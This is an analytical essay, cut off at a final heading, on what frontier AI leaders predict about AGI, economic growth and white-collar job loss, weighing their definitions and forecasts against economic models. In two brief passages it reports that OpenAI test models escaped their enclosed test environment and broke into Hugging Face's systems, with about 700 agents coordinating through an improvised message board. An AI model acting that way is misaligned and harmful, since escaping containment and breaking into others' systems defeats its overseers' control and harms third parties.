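# What the leaders of frontier AI companies say about the economy and society after AGI

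## Who the leaders are and what they mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A small number of companies are trying to build it, and they are often called frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models of their time. In essays, interviews, testimony and policy proposals, their leaders have said that after AGI they expect much faster economic growth, jobs that vanish or change, new ways of sharing income, and hard choices about how much authority to give machines. They disagree about much of this, partly because they hold different views on economics or politics and partly because they use the term AGI to mean different things.

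### The speakers

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and Legg is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Hassabis ran DeepMind until August 2026, when he became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Some later news stories still call Hassabis the chief executive.

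Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with Altman, and started xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Alexandr Wang is its chief AI officer. Mustafa Suleyman, the third co-founder of DeepMind, leads AI work at Microsoft. All of them stand to gain or lose a great deal from how the public and governments see AI.

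Amodei, Altman and Hassabis do most of the talking about AGI, and they came to it by different routes. VandeHei (2026) profiles them briefly in *How to think about the AI gods*, drawing on Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*. Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later fought to restrain the use of the bomb. Altman has an unshakable belief in scaling, the idea that bigger models trained with more computing power will keep getting better. Hassabis doubted scaling, and imagined that scientists and world leaders would oversee AI's development in a laboratory and show it to the public only once they had solved the big problems. These profiles are one journalist's summary of another's impressions, so they deserve some caution, but the three men's forecasts do reflect the split over scaling.

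### What kind of statement it is

A signed essay is usually the best evidence of what a leader thinks, because the author had time to choose the words and add qualifications. News reports tend to lose those qualifications. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the AI he has in mind could be "as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented this as his "strong belief" that the world would face such AI within a year or two. The essay partly supports that wording, since Amodei went on to write of a strong chance that such AI comes very soon, but someone who read only the news story would think he had predicted the one-to-two-year timeline rather than called it possible.

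An essay doesn't commit its author's company to anything. In July 2026 Hassabis published an essay, signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposing that the United States create a body to test the most advanced models. The DeepMind Institute, a publishing platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started, carries the same essay with a disclaimer that its pieces reflect their authors' ideas and are not Google's official view. The disclaimer also covers an essay there by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, who evaluate eleven economic policies for a world with AGI, so it would be a mistake to call those policies Google's plan. A staff member's blog post is even weaker evidence of what a company will do than an essay by its chief executive, though its analysis may well be better.

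Interview remarks are the least carefully considered of these statements, and speakers sometimes choose their words for effect. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a point at which AI transforms the world in ways no one can predict. He later told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he had deliberately chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to get governments and economists to prepare. He used the "foothills" phrase again in his July essay.

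Company documents are official, but companies rewrite them. OpenAI published a charter in 2018 that put AGI at the center of its mission. In April 2026 it published a new set of principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that Altman had shifted attention from a future AGI towards present problems and the question of power. In *Our principles*, OpenAI commits to updating its positions as it learns more. A proposal that a company addresses to lawmakers is also an opening position in a negotiation.

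### Four definitions

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and he is the most specific about what he means. His list, which he first published in 2024 and repeated in January 2026, has six properties:

- The model beats a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that matter, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything a person working remotely uses: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
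- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and work through it alone, asking questions where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can do unrelated jobs or collaborate on one.

He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The last two items are about quantity rather than how clever the model is. His forecasts depend heavily on them, because ten million artificial geniuses would be a new labor force, while a single one would matter little to the economy.

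OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends only on how well a system does work that people would pay for, not on how it thinks. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. A system might be smarter than most people and still be too unreliable, or too badly connected to the physical world, to do most of their jobs, so it could meet this definition without meeting the charter's.

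In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". The system must be able to come up with an important conjecture, not just prove one. It should be able to produce a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity, or create a new genre of art, as Picasso and Mozart did. He regards the ability to learn new things in any domain as close to the definition of "general", and pointed out that nobody had yet found a way for models to keep learning after their training ends. He also included physical intelligence, the control that elite athletes have over their bodies. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for such a system.

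Legg divides AGI into levels. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including that of exceptional people. Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, so the two co-founders can give different dates for AGI without disagreeing.

The stage beyond AGI is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The leaders also disagree about where it begins. Altman had told Kantrowitz that AGI was under-defined, and that he wished everyone could agree it had already passed and focus on superintelligence. Hassabis replied "absolutely not", and objected to turning AGI into a marketing term for commercial gain. Kantrowitz then suggested that a machine able to do everything on Hassabis's list would count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual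 humans have done those things. He reserves the term for abilities beyond those of the human brain, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites. Amodei's powerful AI falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Each copy is a recognizably human sort of genius, but millions of them running at many times human speed could get through work that no human institution could.

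### One model, several verdicts

An AI model might be able to plan and carry out a month of original chemistry research, directing the laboratory's robots through a computer, and also write excellent software and good legal briefs. But nobody would trust it to run a household, which involves cooking, fixing taps and watching a toddler, and it would be no use to a joiner dealing with a warped board.

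| Test | Verdict on this model |
| --- | --- |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Passes, if it is as good in most other fields and can run in millions of copies. He does not ask for a body. |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on how one measures "most economically valuable work". |
| Hassabis in January 2026, with physical intelligence | Fails. |
| Hassabis in July 2026, cognitive capabilities only | Probably fails. Running a household takes attention and judgment as well as hands. |
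| Superintelligence | Fails. It is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. |

Whether the model meets OpenAI's definition depends on what "most" means. If it means most of the money paid in wages, the model does well, since many highly paid people work at screens. If it means most hours or most jobs, the model may fail, because nurses, cooks, drivers and builders count for more. Unpaid housework hardly counts, since cleaning and childcare have a price only when a household hires someone to do them. A system could therefore meet the definition without being able to do work that takes up much of many people's lives.

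Anyone who accepts the charter's definition and predicts AGI by 2029 is also predicting that machines will be better than people at most paid work by then. The prediction about technology therefore includes a forecast about the labor market, with no separate argument for it. The definition leaves open whether employers will actually replace people with machines. A machine can outperform a worker but cost more, customers may want a person, or the law may require one. The work that counts as economically valuable also changes over time. When machines make some kind of work very cheap, it stops being a large part of what is economically valuable, and the remaining value is in whatever people still do better.

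Hassabis's definition of AGI, a system that can do everything a mind can do, doesn't by itself imply that AGI will take most jobs. That conclusion requires a further, disputable step. Amodei's definition is closer to OpenAI's on this point than its wording suggests. It never mentions economic value, but it describes a system with all the tools of a remote employee and more skill than the best humans, which implies that the system could replace remote workers.

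Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. They cite Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of the term. The best evidence for their point is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which for years had terms that depended on AGI and so gave both companies a financial reason to care how it was defined. Their further claim, that the term refers to no particular imminent technology, is less convincing now, given what AI systems can do.

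### What the models can do, and what OpenAI calls it

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, works directly inside other software. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI rates it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company has been less successful at controlling its models. In July it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their enclosed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

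OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that the term had become marketing. Altman seems to agree on that point. According to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that relays newspaper coverage, he told a podcast a few days earlier that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term". Australian specialists disputed the announcement in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The leaders' definitions differ so much that Brockman can be right by his own standard while Astra falls short of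 Hassabis's.

### The dates

Amodei's "1–2 years" dates from January 2026, so his range starts between early 2027 and early 2028, and he gives no latest date. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade.

Altman gives no year for AGI. In a July 2026 podcast, he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that came before Astra, was near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese summary of the conversation by 龙玥.

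Hassabis has shortened his forecast the most. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, which would mean 2031 at the earliest. In May he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 possible. In July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that it was probably "only a few short years away". By October his forecast was two to three years, or roughly late 2028 to late 2029, according to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of his Wall Street Journal interview.

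The January figure was for a system that also had physical intelligence, while the July and October definitions mention only cognitive abilities, which makes the goal easier. Evidence may have persuaded a skeptic, but nothing he has said shows how much of the change comes from faster progress and how much from the narrower goal.

The leaders' dates reflect a disagreement about what is still missing. Amodei relies on scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. In January Hassabis thought one or two more big breakthroughs were probably necessary, in areas like continual learning, memory and long-term planning. Both also watch for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI systems that do AI research to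 determine the pace of progress within the next few years. In May Hassabis described the situation as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents were making engineers much more productive but the systems were not yet improving on their own.

Altman expects robots to reach the general public suddenly, as ChatGPT did, in two to three years. If AGI has to include a body, as Hassabis said in January, it is still some years away even by Altman's forecast, although Altman calls AGI "very close."

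## How fast they expect the economy to grow

When the leaders talk about "abundance", they mean a future in which AI has made intelligence, and then most goods and services, plentiful. The word covers three predictions: researchers will make discoveries many times faster, the economy will grow at 10% or more a year compared with the roughly 2% that is usual in rich countries, and goods will become so cheap that scarcity ends and money stops mattering. None of these follows automatically from the others. A cure for Alzheimer's would transform old age but might barely change GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. An economy could also grow at a record pace for decades while people still needed money for rent.

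Differences in growth rates look small but they compound. At a growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years | Years to grow 20-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 151 |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 times | 31 |
| 20% | 4 | 6.2 times | 16 |

The last column is there because output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024). An economy growing 20% a year would grow that much in about 16 years.

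### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei makes the most detailed case, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He assumes that powerful AI already exists and asks what happens over the following five to ten years. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

His starting point is a concept from economics, marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and what runs short once there is plenty of it? He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

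- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and experiments on people take years.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb predictor sees only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and their right to refuse.
- Physical laws are absolute.

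He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace slower ones on animals.

He then applies this to biology, where he argues that much of the progress comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year. Most of these are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks talent limits how often they happen, because the same few researchers often make several of them, many could have come years earlier, and successful projects often began as poorly funded afterthoughts. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI could speed up discovery at least tenfold and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. By then he expects medicine to have beaten nearly all infectious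 disease and most cancer, and perhaps to have doubled the human lifespan to about 150 years.

Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle, but Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, in nine months. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

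The premise about talent seems the weakest to me-free readers of the field, since the evidence for it fits other explanations.

The same few scientists may keep making discoveries because they are the most skilled, or because they have the best laboratories and the most money. The CRISPR example is also ambiguous, because part of the delay came from missing data, which is on Amodei's own list of limits. Biologists worked out in the mid-2000s that CRISPR was a bacterial immune system by matching its sequences to the genomes of viruses, which they could do only once the databases held enough genomes.

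The tenfold figure also requires AI to speed up nearly every step of the work. If AI can't shorten the steps that take up a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project at most ten times faster. If those steps take up half the time, it makes the project at most twice as fast. Amodei's solution is to run many projects at once, which produces more discoveries a year even if each takes as long as before. But that also requires more laboratories, animals and patients.

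Amodei is less confident about economies than about science, because economies are complex and depend heavily on what people will accept. Several East Asian economies grew at about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and he thinks poor countries could match that with AI advice on economic policy. The spread of new technology might add another 10 percentage points. He calls 20% annual growth in these countries a "dream scenario" and says it won't happen by default.

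He also says this rate would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in 5 to 10 years, and take much of the rest of the developing world past the current American level. His claim is only partly right. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's GDP per person is roughly $13,000, so sub-Saharan Africa would need the full decade, and longer once population growth is counted. To pass his American figure of $75,000 in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000, and India and most other poor countries are below that.

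### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Altman gives no growth rate in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), but he opens by saying that "the takeoff has started". He argues that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on progress and that both will become abundant in the 2030s. He expects progress to accelerate as AI speeds up AI research and robots eventually run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make more robots. He calls the singularity "gentle" because he expects people to get used to each new advance before the next one arrives.

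Altman's evidence that this has begun includes scientists who say they are two or three times more productive with AI, which McKay also mentions in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*. These are self-reports, and a scientist who analyzes data three times faster still has to wait for the experiment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi makes the more basic objection that Altman is trying to reassure people when the default outcome is that things go badly. All of these growth forecasts assume that people keep AI safe enough to enjoy the results. By July 2026, Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

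Hassabis has said in interviews that AI could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times as fast. The speed implies a rough growth rate, though it isn't clear what "ten times as big" would measure. A 20-fold rise over about 250 years is growth of 1.2% a year. The same rise in 25 years takes about 13% a year, and a rise ten times larger takes about 24%. On this reading, his comparison is at least as bold as Amodei's dream scenario, and it isn't limited to poor countries.

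Musk goes further than the other leaders. At an investment forum in November 2025, he guessed that money will stop being relevant at some point if AI and robots keep improving. His idea of a universal high income depends on this. Past growth gives little support for the prediction, since output has already risen 20-fold and people still use money. Money is a way of deciding who gets things in limited supply. Musk himself said that electricity and raw materials would stay limited, and land in the places where people most want to live would too.

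Some economists expect human-made goods to stay scarce too, because buyers will value the human touch. Cunningham (2026) doubts this, because people have spent 200 years replacing human-made goods, such as the local tailor's clothes and the local musician's performances, with machine-made ones, and AI will let them replace more. Even if he is right, land and energy would still be scarce. Advanced AI and robotics could plausibly make goods very cheap, but Musk's claim that money will disappear is much stronger, and he hasn't given an argument that supports it.

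### Why growth might speed up, and what could stop it

The economic argument for fast growth is easiest to see in Korinek's 2024 paper. In farming societies, output depended on land and labor. Land was fixed, so a larger population meant less for each person. In industrial economies, output depends on capital and labor:

Y = A·F(K, L)

Here Y is output, A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labor. Companies can build more capital, but they can't build more workers, so labor is the bottleneck. With AGI, and robots that can do any physical job, the formula becomes:

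Y = A·F(K, L + M)

M stands for computers and robots that can replace workers completely. Growth speeds up because companies can build as many of these as they like, so labor no longer limits output, and because AI researchers make A grow faster.

The conclusion depends on robots arriving soon after AGI. Korinek assumes they will, though he also notes that they will probably take more than five years if AGI comes quickly. His formula for AGI leaves out land, which his formula for farming societies included. That is reasonable for software, but less so for an economy that needs sites for power stations and ore for robots. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects AI to take over all the work that is essential for growth, after which output grows as fast as the supply of computing power. Growth is then limited by how quickly chips, data centers and power plants can be built.

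Before that point, slow tasks matter a great deal. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. In the model, different tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of limited use without more of the others. An architect who can draw up plans in a minute doesn't get houses built any sooner without more bricklayers. The paper compares three scenarios and attaches no probabilities to them.

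| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The extreme scenario is in the range Amodei has in mind, so mainstream economic tools can produce such numbers, but only with strong assumptions. One is that businesses adopt AI quickly. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, most of them for only some of their work, so by the paper's estimate AI did about a tenth of the work it was suited to. In the extreme scenario, it does 60% of that work by 2030. Businesses adopted many earlier technologies much more slowly, although people have taken up language models unusually fast.

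The result for science is the least favorable to Amodei's forecast. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of useful ideas by only 0.61% by 2030, because research still has to wait for physical tasks and a burst of extra research adds to knowledge gradually. But the model doesn't really test his forecast, which is for a tenfold speedup in biology. The model covers the whole economy over only a few years, and its AI has affected only half of cognitive work, well short of powerful AI. Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways in which research and automation reinforce each other, and they say their estimate for innovation is probably a lower bound.

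Altman expects robots that build robots to overcome the physical bottleneck, and Amodei expects AI to gradually find ways around the slow steps. Both arguments are reasonable for the long run, but they are weaker support for specific dates, because people will have to build the first generation of robots and laboratories at today's speed.

The public is divided about how capable AI will become. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They found that 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would.

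### Why wages might fall before jobs do

In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) try to explain why the economy has changed so little if AI is already so capable. They argue that most tests measure the wrong thing because they compare one AI with one person, while the competitors in a market are organizations. Their model is in a companion paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), and they stress that its results are scenarios, not forecasts.

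The model separates competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. Its example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Coordinators score 1 at both but are excellent at helping others work together.

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, a kind of average that a low score pulls down sharply:

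L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 at each skill, so their competence is 5, almost three times the coder's alone, though neither has learned anything new. The paper calls this "mosaic intelligence", and it is why a team of people with uneven skills can beat an AI that is better than each of them alone. The researchers also tested 100 people in six subjects, according to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report. A person's score in one subject barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

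Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully get. Adding people lets them specialize, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose more information in handoffs. With coordination c, the best size in the example is:

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

At c = 0.75, the level of the coders and writers, the best firm size is 6. At 0.9 it is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once c passes 1, there is no best size, because every additional member makes the others more productive. Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so smarter workers make a firm of any size more productive without changing its best size.

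Before AI arrives, the two best firms each have six specialists and a coordinator. Each firm makes 91 units and sells them for 0.30 each, for a total of 27.3. Competition leaves no profit, so all of this goes to pay, about 4.15 for each specialist and 2.41 for the coordinator. Anyone who doesn't work in a firm gets 0.25. The specialists earn much more because there are only twelve of them and customers want far more than they can produce.

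An AI then arrives that only matches the average person. Anyone can run another copy for a fixed computing cost, so AI firms enter the market and expand until the price falls to their production cost. Specialist pay falls to 2.90 and coordinator pay to 1.30. A seven-person firm now has 18.7 to spend on pay, which implies a price of about 0.21. Nobody loses their job, because the human teams are still productive and their members still earn far more than 0.25. AI has removed part of the premium people earned for being scarce, and pay can fall a long way before anyone would be better off leaving.

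If AI then becomes better than every human at coding and writing but no better at coordination, AI firms stay at about seven copies. Specialists' pay drops to 0.39, below coordinators' pay of 0.48. If AI's coordination passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the largest markets, and its cost per unit falls towards zero as it grows. This is the closest any of these economists come to Musk's world of almost free goods. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity would probably prevent this outcome.

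It is uncertain how close AI is to that threshold. The paper cites tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. It also treats the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a coordination failure, because the agents acted on false shared beliefs and neglected their assigned work. But about 700 agents organized the break-in through a message board they had improvised, which suggests they could coordinate fairly well on something nobody wanted them to do.

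Imas draws two lessons from the work: people should track how well AI agents coordinate, and AI will probably affect wages before employment. The second lesson depends on the assumptions. The work also includes versions of the example in which workers' outside option, meaning what they could get elsewhere, is 1 instead of 0.25. In one version, wages are already at that floor, so they don't change while a firm gradually replaces its specialists. In another, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when AI firms become cheaper than human ones. Wages fall first only if workers earn well above their outside option and employers can cut pay. Korinek and colleagues point out that when firms are slow to lower wages, the fall in demand for workers reduces employment instead.

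Early evidence partly fits the wages-first view. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations by how much their workers actually use AI. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the most exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. But the lowest earners lost the most and top earners showed no significant change, whereas in the model the specialists lose much of their pay.

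### The economy so far

In the autumn of 2026, economists still saw little trace of AI in the economy as a whole. In September, Korinek and colleagues described its effects on the labor market as muted, even though people were using it far more. They think this may be because the effects will stay small, or because a more extreme scenario has only just begun. Imas wrote in his announcement of the coordination model that the broader economy seemed almost unchanged.

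A real acceleration should be easy to notice. Even the 5.4% growth in the substantial scenario would exceed the 4.7% the US economy grew in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. But fast growth alone wouldn't prove the leaders right, because a new data center counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if its AI never makes anyone more productive.

Output per hour worked is a better sign of whether AI is making the economy more efficient. Korinek and colleagues use a related measure, total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. In their model, it grows 1% a year without AI. By 2030, it grows 1.2% a year in the modest scenario and 7.3% in the extreme one.

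Amodei's forecast starts only once powerful AI exists, so the lack of a visible boom doesn't refute it. GDP also leaves out some benefits, such as most of the help people get from AI at home. And in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change comes after 2027, so data from 2026 can't show which is happening.

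## Whether AI will take most office jobs

The economy as a whole can look stable while particular groups of workers are in trouble. The leaders openly disagree about whether AI will take most office jobs. Some of the confusion arises because "take a job" can mean several things. Suppose a law firm employs ten paralegals who spend much of their week searching documents for evidence, and the firm buys an AI system that can do the searching.

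| What happens | At the law firm | Where it would show up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI automates a task | The ten paralegals stop searching documents and handle more cases | Output per worker |
| Jobs disappear | The firm dismisses three paralegals | Layoffs and claims for unemployment benefits |
| Nobody gets hired | Three paralegals leave for other reasons and the firm doesn't replace them | Hiring of young workers |
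| Unemployment lasts | People who lost these jobs, or never got them, find no other work for years | The national unemployment rate |

Job displacement includes hires that never happen as well as dismissals. The missing hires are much easier to overlook because no one loses a job. A graduate who would have become a paralegal may wait tables or go back to university instead, and she counts as unemployed only if she has no job and is looking for one.

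### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He was thinking particularly of jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting. He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people have no job.

Axios reported that he and others feared companies would first stop creating new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the workers they still have. If that's right, the first sign would be weak hiring while unemployment still looked normal.

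Amodei repeated the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026). He also restated it that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Where Axios had written "wipe out", Amodei wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and a little later he described them as "disrupted". A disrupted job may still exist, with the same person doing it differently. His restatement also left out the unemployment figure. He complained that some critics thought he was saying AI was already displacing workers, and he agreed that it probably wasn't.

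He has never given a probability. "Could" might mean a 10% or a 70% chance, so even a healthy job market in May 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

### Do the two numbers fit together?

The US labor force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, is about 170 million.

| Unemployment rate | People out of work | Increase from 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 6.8 million | |
| 10% | 17 million | 10.2 million |
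| 20% | 34 million | 27.2 million |

There is no official count of entry-level office jobs, but a rough estimate is possible using payroll records from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of workers in those records, and about 57% of that age group worked in the two-fifths of occupations where AI could do the most. If the same shares held nationwide, at most about 9 million of the 163 million Americans with jobs would be people of that age in such occupations. If AI took half of their jobs, and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 6.7%.

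This definition is narrow, since plenty of people over 25 have junior office jobs. For the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs to add 10.2 million people to the unemployed, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs, or one in eight of all jobs. That's possible with a broad definition. Reaching 20% unemployment would require 54 million, and it isn't believable that a third of American workers have entry-level office jobs. Both figures assume that nobody who loses a job finds another, and they would double if half of those people did.

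For unemployment to reach 20%, the upper end of Amodei's forecast, AI would also have to take many jobs that are neither junior nor in offices, or the people who lost work would have to cut their spending so much that other businesses laid off staff too. Amodei might well accept this, because he expects powerful AI to be able to do most jobs. But 20% unemployment is a far bolder prediction than the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, and evidence about graduates does little to support it. The US rate briefly reached almost 15% in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses, and it hasn't been near 20% since the 1930s.

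### Why AI might differ from a tractor

Amodei acknowledges that people have made similar predictions before and been wrong, and in his January essay he uses the history of farming to explain why. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, but farmers could do ten times as much of the part that was left. Eventually combine harvesters did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and only a few percent do now, but people found work in factories and later in offices.

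Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, partly because it is improving so quickly. In two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and people can't change professions that fast. He concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful, and that employment could recover afterwards.

AI's breadth matters more, because it could stop employment from recovering. A graduate who can't get a job in finance would normally try consulting or law, which require similar abilities, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs the economy creates, whereas tractors couldn't do the factory jobs that farmers moved into. Amodei therefore calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Anthropic uses almost the same phrase in a 2026 policy paper, but says only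 that AI may become such a substitute if its capabilities keep advancing.

Amodei also thinks that AI is moving up the range of human ability from the bottom. It went from mediocre to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. He worries that people of lower intellectual ability, whatever their profession, will have no other work to move into and could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass. This seems to me the weakest part of his argument, because models don't have a single level of ability. They can do some tasks that most experts can't and still fail at others that a new employee finds easy.

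His last reason is that AI companies deliberately look for what their models can't do. In the past, workers could rely on doing the tasks a machine couldn't, even if that meant only loading raw material into it. When users find something an AI model can't do, its developer can collect examples and train the next model on them, often within months. That works well for skills, but it's less clear how training would help when a client wants, or the law requires, a person to be answerable for the advice.

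Amodei discusses several objections and concedes the most to the argument that businesses will be slow to adopt AI. His forecast therefore allows up to five years, although he suspects that powerful AI will arrive well before then. He also says that startups can help older companies adopt AI, or drive them out of business. He seems to underestimate the delay. Kahn recalls that in early 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. A year later this was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the figure was 20–40%.

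He is less convinced that people will move into physical work, since machines already do much of it and AI will speed up the development of robots. He is a little more open to the idea that some jobs need a human touch. But he notes that many people find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his own sister preferred Claude's bedside manner to her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy.

Economists also object that comparative advantage could keep people employed even if AI is better at every task. Suppose an AI drafts contracts 1,000 times as fast as a person and answers clients' calls ten times as fast. A firm with limited computing power should use the AI for contracts and pay a person to answer the phone. Amodei replies that the cost of dealing with people at all could outweigh the benefit, and that their wages could be very low. His point about wages is stronger. The firm won't pay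 a person more than it would cost to have AI answer the calls. That cost is high while computing power is scarce, because answering calls uses computing power that could go to contracts. As computing gets cheaper, the most a person can earn falls too.

### Ten times the output

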